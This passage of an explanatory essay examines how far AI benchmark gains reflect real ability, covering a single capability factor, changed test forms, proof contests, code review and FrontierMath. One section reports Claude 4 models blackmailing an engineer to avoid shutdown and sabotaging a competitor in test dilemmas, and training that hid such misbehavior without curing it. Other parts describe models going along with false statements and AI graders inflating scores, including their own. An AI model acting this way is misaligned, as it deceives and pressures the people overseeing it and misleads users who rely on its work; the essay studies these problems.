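Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to explain scores using a single number for each model. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

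score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. The researchers put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a benchmark where D is 1.77 and α is 1, GPT-4o would score 50 percent and GPT-5 about 71 percent.

This one number explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. It also tracked models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. A formula based on capability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for formulas based on a single benchmark. Combining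 benchmarks therefore seems to give a better measure than most benchmarks do alone, although time horizons are also measured on a set of test tasks.

A shared factor could mean that models have a general ability that helps with many tasks, but it could also arise without one. Newer phones have better cameras and longer battery life, so the two are correlated across ten years of phones. A good camera doesn't make a battery last longer, but manufacturers improved both. Similarly, AI developers might have added practice for coding, math and science questions at the same time because every company wanted to do well on the same benchmarks.

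Epoch AI's own posts describe part of this problem. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes the dominant factor to models' tendency to improve on many benchmarks at once. *benchmark scores are well correlated* adds that correlations are higher when a benchmark has few results spread over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The more skeptical *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says such an index measures a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, which could be a distorted reflection of real capability.

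The train-before-test experiment described earlier is evidence for a general ability, because benchmarks agreed more once every model had the same preparation. Equal preparation should have reduced the agreement if it had come only from some developers practicing more than others. However, the wide range of model sizes could have produced much of the agreement.

A dominant factor also doesn't rule out smaller ones. Truong and colleagues found eight in the MMLU-Pro results alone, using a test meant to exclude patterns that arise by chance. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their equation predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were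 optimizing for different things. An analysis they cite found that the second most important factor in the scores was "Claudiness", its name for strong coding combined with poor vision and math, which was common among Claude models up to 2025.

Such profiles suggest that training for one kind of task didn't fully carry over to others. They matter most when someone is choosing between leading models. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, while the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The common factor easily separates a 2023 model from a 2025 one, but two models released in the same season can differ more in what their developers trained them for than in general ability.

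## What does changing the form of the test reveal?

A tester can use a construct shift to measure how far training carries over to other kinds of task. With the word problems from earlier, the tester could keep the construct, mathematical reasoning, and change any of four things:

| What changes | Familiar form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Surface story | A shopper compares two prices | A nurse compares two doses |
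| Type of answer | A whole number | An explanation of the mistake in someone else's solution |
| Setting | One question in a chat | One step in preparing a shop's accounts |
| Judge | A program that checks the number | A teacher who reads the working |

Factory-GSM changed only the story. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, describes a way to change the type of answer. A language model edits a multiple-choice question just enough to make all the original options wrong, then adds "None of the above" as the correct one. A model that picks the most familiar-looking option will fail. But if the editing model mistakenly leaves an original option correct, a model that reasons properly will also lose the point, so someone has to check the edited questions.

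### How much of a gain carries over

To allow for a difference in difficulty between the two forms, the tester needs a baseline, preferably the same model before the training in question. Suppose the scores are:

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 60 | 50 |
| Trained model | 85 | 55 |
| Gain | 25 | 5 |

share of the gain that transfers = (55 − 50) / (85 − 60) = 5 / 25 = 20 percent

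The other 20 points of the gain did not transfer. They equal the Inflation Score from the experiment with look-alike data, which subtracts the 10-point difference in difficulty: (85 − 55) − (60 − 50) = 20.

With 400 items in each form, the 20-point shortfall has a standard error of just under 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5-point gain has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the share that transferred could be anything from nothing to almost half.

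The calculation can understate how much of a gain transfers when the new form is very hard. Suppose the baseline scored 60 on the old form but only 5 on the new one, and scores on both forms follow the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmarks, with equal steepness. An improvement that raises the old score to 85 would then raise the new one to only about 17. The calculation would show about half the gain transferring, even though the underlying improvement was the same on both forms.

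People can serve as a rough baseline when no suitable model exists. The MathArena team's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 percent on text problems with a final answer and 94.9 percent on Kangaroo, a contest for middle-school students that relies on pictures. The team concluded that models are worse at visual reasoning, because people find Kangaroo much easier than the text contests. Without that comparison, the two scores would suggest that the model's ability on text problems transfers fully to problems with pictures.

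### From final answers to full proofs

Contests such as the AIME require a numerical answer, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) requires a complete proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. Leading models were then matching top human contestants on final-answer contests. Expert human graders gave the best model's proofs 30 percent of the points, and seven of the 11 models earned less than 5 percent.

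The USAMO is also harder than the AIME, so difficulty explains some of the gap. The models' mistakes are better evidence of the effects of training for final answers. One problem asked for all the numbers that met a condition. Alibaba's QwQ correctly derived that every even number did, but then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and gave only 2. Other models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which often produces the right number but is not a proof. Petrov and colleagues attribute these mistakes to reinforcement learning that rewards a clearly marked final answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models with and without such rewards.

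The gap was still there a few months later. Balunovic and colleagues found that GPT-5, which averaged 91 percent on final-answer contests, scored 38 percent on the proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That was three points short of a bronze medal, even though the model had chosen its best proof from 32 attempts at each problem.

By 2026 the gap had closed for the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on that year's USAMO. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores from the official graders at the IMO in July. The 2025 results therefore did not reflect a lasting limit of language models. The scores don't show whether skill at final answers eventually carried over to proofs or developers began training for proofs directly.

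The MathArena team has since changed the form again. For its BrokenArXiv test, the team alters a statement from the abstract of a recent research paper to make it false, then asks the model to prove the false version. The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
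| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 9.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 led Step 3.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, by 12 points on final answers but by only 2 on proofs, and it did worse at rejecting false statements. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 10 points on final answers and by 34 on rejecting false statements. These comparisons are between finished models, not one model before and after training, and the USAMO has only six problems. Still, the final-answer scores were little indication that GPT-5.4 would beat Opus 4.6 by 48 points on proofs.

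BrokenArXiv probably measures more than mathematical ability. A model can detect signs that a statement is false and still try to prove it when asked, so a low score may reflect a tendency to go along with users. This tendency is as bad as a mathematical error for a mathematician who relies on the model's proofs.

Proofs also have to be graded, and AI graders have been unreliable. In the 2025 study, some AI graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 22. In the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own USAMO solutions 59 percent, compared with 47 percent after human review. GPT-5.4 stayed within a point of the human scores for three models. Jurnalul mentions four other perfect IMO scores from 2026, but graders based on Claude awarded them, so they deserve less weight.

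### Good behavior on a familiar test

Tests of how a model behaves have the same weakness as tests of what it can do. In some fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this behavior.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the test task. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new dilemmas in which an AI system with a strong goal could achieve that goal unethically, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI refused to do so. The rate of misbehavior on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the training responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much data it fell to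 about 1 percent.

But this kind of training did not reduce misbehavior in automated audits that put the model in other situations. Hiding the test's dilemmas would have made no difference, because the training used different ones. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

They then trained the model on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. This is quite different from the test, where the model itself has to act. Still, this training matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave), combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent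 in one experiment.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making training look less like the test, because the team also produced the advice responses differently from the responses to the look-alike dilemmas. Claude rewrote the advice responses to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Better answers may therefore explain much of the advantage. The experiment does show that two models can do equally well on a behavioral test and differ on a broader audit.

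### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines much smaller changes of form. This Google benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

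The top five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

Most of that fall could come from the stricter scoring. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time, even if the variations are no harder than the originals. The family score is useful to a company that wants to automate a task and can't tolerate occasional errors. Comparing accuracy on the originals with accuracy on the variations would show whether a skill carries over to new wording.

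The choice of questions also complicates that comparison. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those errors were presumably due to chance, which would make the variations look easier than the originals. The scores also apply only to easy questions that at least one model had got wrong, not to easy questions in general.

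*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and language models to make similar mistakes. People also tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, so carelessness alone doesn't explain them. A model that fails on a variation may therefore have much the same uneven ability as people. Testing people on the same variations would help distinguish this from a habit the model picked up in training.

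### Code that passes the tests

In programming, a tester can keep the task and change only the method of grading. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a reported problem. The model writes a fix, called a patch. Two sets of automated tests then check the patch, as Epoch AI explains.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

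Maintainers are stricter than automated tests, and METR adjusted for this. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets 50 percent. The adjustment reduced the average gap between acceptance rates and automated test scores from 35 percentage points to 24, so the maintainers' strictness accounts for about 11 points of the original gap.

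The 68 percent figure comes from only 47 patches, so it has a standard error of almost 7 points, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. An error of that size would change the 24-point gap by only 3 or 4 points, so it is safe to say that many patches that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers. Their objections ranged from untidy code to fixes that didn't solve the problem.

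A model with no preparation for the benchmark might also have a gap, so the gap doesn't show that training inflated the test scores. Comparing newer models with older ones comes closer to the transfer calculation, but the evidence from that comparison is weak. Test scores rose faster than acceptance rates by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

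Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted few more of its patches because the code was poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. Evidently, when a gain in test results doesn't lead to more accepted patches in one generation of models, part of it can still do so in the next.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have solved many of the code quality problems, and newer models might do better anyway.

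Sometimes the original grading is wrong. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid fixes, though METR found this for only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. Answer keys also contain mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. It found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible, so a model that learned more physics could lose points on those questions.

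### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence that training on test-like problems can build real ability comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, nearly all unpublished, whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 percent, according to eWeek's *FrontierMath Benchmark Exposes AI Struggles in Advanced Math*. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts puts the best score at 94 percent by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part.

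Those scores alone would leave doubt about whether developers had optimized for the test. FrontierMath problems require final answers, a format that suits training by reinforcement learning. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, along with their solutions. But Anthropic, which had no such role, was not far behind. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a Tier 4 score of 88 percent for Anthropic's model in June.

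Over the same months, models solved problems that had not been written as test items and whose answers nobody knew. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, with proofs that a computer could check. In October, it released 722 manuscripts by one model. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says these fall into 372 families and came from about 4,000 attempted problems, mostly with one prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts.

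Open problems differ in form from familiar tests about as much as any test can. They have no answer key that could leak, and developers can't write similar problems with known solutions, as they can for a contest. A model that had learned only the conventions of FrontierMath could not have produced these proofs.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected to an earlier success, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It argued that OpenAI would have needed to give its older models the same problem to show that the new one was more capable. Otherwise, the success might have come from better prompting or from trying many problems until one worked. A mathematician did get the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result.

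This objection gives good reason to doubt that one model made a leap, but it does little to weaken the claim that models have real mathematical ability, because a correct proof is correct however many other problems the model failed to solve. If an older model could do it too, models had real ability earlier. The failures help put the test scores in perspective. The October results amount to roughly one family for every 11 problems attempted, far below 94 percent, although open problems are also much harder.

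We can't tell from the successes which part of the training produced the ability, since companies were improving their models in many ways at once. Practice on problems with checkable answers probably contributed a lot. Models can learn from their mistakes in math because answers are right or wrong, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, which traces AI's progress from 2021, when an OpenAI model got 55 percent on grade-school problems and a group of children aged nine to 12 got 60, through the SAT and high-school contests to open problems.

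Other fields may not follow, because most lack this advantage. A computer proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a model that gets better at satisfying it gets better at proving theorems. In most other work, the reward in training comes from a stand-in for success, such as a set of tests, a list of grading criteria or another model's rating. Training can then raise the model's score on the stand-in more than it improves the work, and METR's rejected patches show how much the two can differ even in programming.

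Several commentators doubt that the success in math is good evidence of how well AI can do other jobs. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, compares AI companies to a country that trains its people mainly in math. Math ability helps people learn other difficult subjects, but Hanson doubts that it would help enough to make the country rich. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's own usage data that models do much worse on messy real work than on benchmarks, which favor tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

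Experience with the IMO supports some of this caution. In the interview *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes math videos, three years earlier whether an AI system that won an IMO gold medal would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson replied that the medal would turn out to be another benchmark, and Patel now thinks he was right. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* said that mathematics has goals other than solving problems.

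None of this proves that practice fails to build ability where answers are hard to check. Without a reliable way to judge answers, it is hard to train a model well for a task and just as hard to tell whether the training worked.

### What a new form costs

A new form can require a second ability, such as reading diagrams, and models may be far worse at it than at the one being tested. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduces 85 visual puzzles that involve tangled loops, counting shapes and the like. Three people averaged 96 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent, although Fable ranks high in reasoning and coding.

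The same thing can happen when the language changes. GPT-5.5 wrote nearly perfect USAMO proofs in English but solved only 17 percent of the problems in ArXivLean, where it had to write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. ArXivLean's problems also come from current research, so both the language and the mathematics are harder. To find out which caused the lower score, a tester has to change only one of them at a time.

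Changing a test also makes it hard to follow progress. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42 percent of the original problems, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). The corrections raised every model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had set a record of 31 percent on Tier 4 in January. Fable 5 scored 88 percent in June, but on the corrected version, so the difference between the two scores overstates the improvement.

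A tester can connect the two versions by running the same models on both, but this costs money and requires that the old models still be available. MathArena, which retires contests once models have mastered them, saves money by estimating some of the missing scores from other models' results. That works for tracking overall progress, but it assumes that a model's scores follow the usual pattern across tests. The estimates could therefore hide a model that does well only on familiar tasks, which is the case a new form should reveal.

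Finally, a new form of test does not stay new for long. Models went from doing poorly on full proofs to scoring almost perfectly in a year, and the best models mastered ARC-AGI-3 within months of its release. Google has published about a fifth of the questions in Humanity's First Exam. It is also offering $50,000 in prizes to members of the public who find tasks that the best models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest should give testers new forms, but developers will also learn what to train on next from any entries that become public.

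A tester can delay this by preparing several forms in advance and announcing each one only after scoring the models on it. The first scores on each form would then come from models whose developers had not deliberately prepared for it. Later scores would not have that advantage, even if the items stayed secret.
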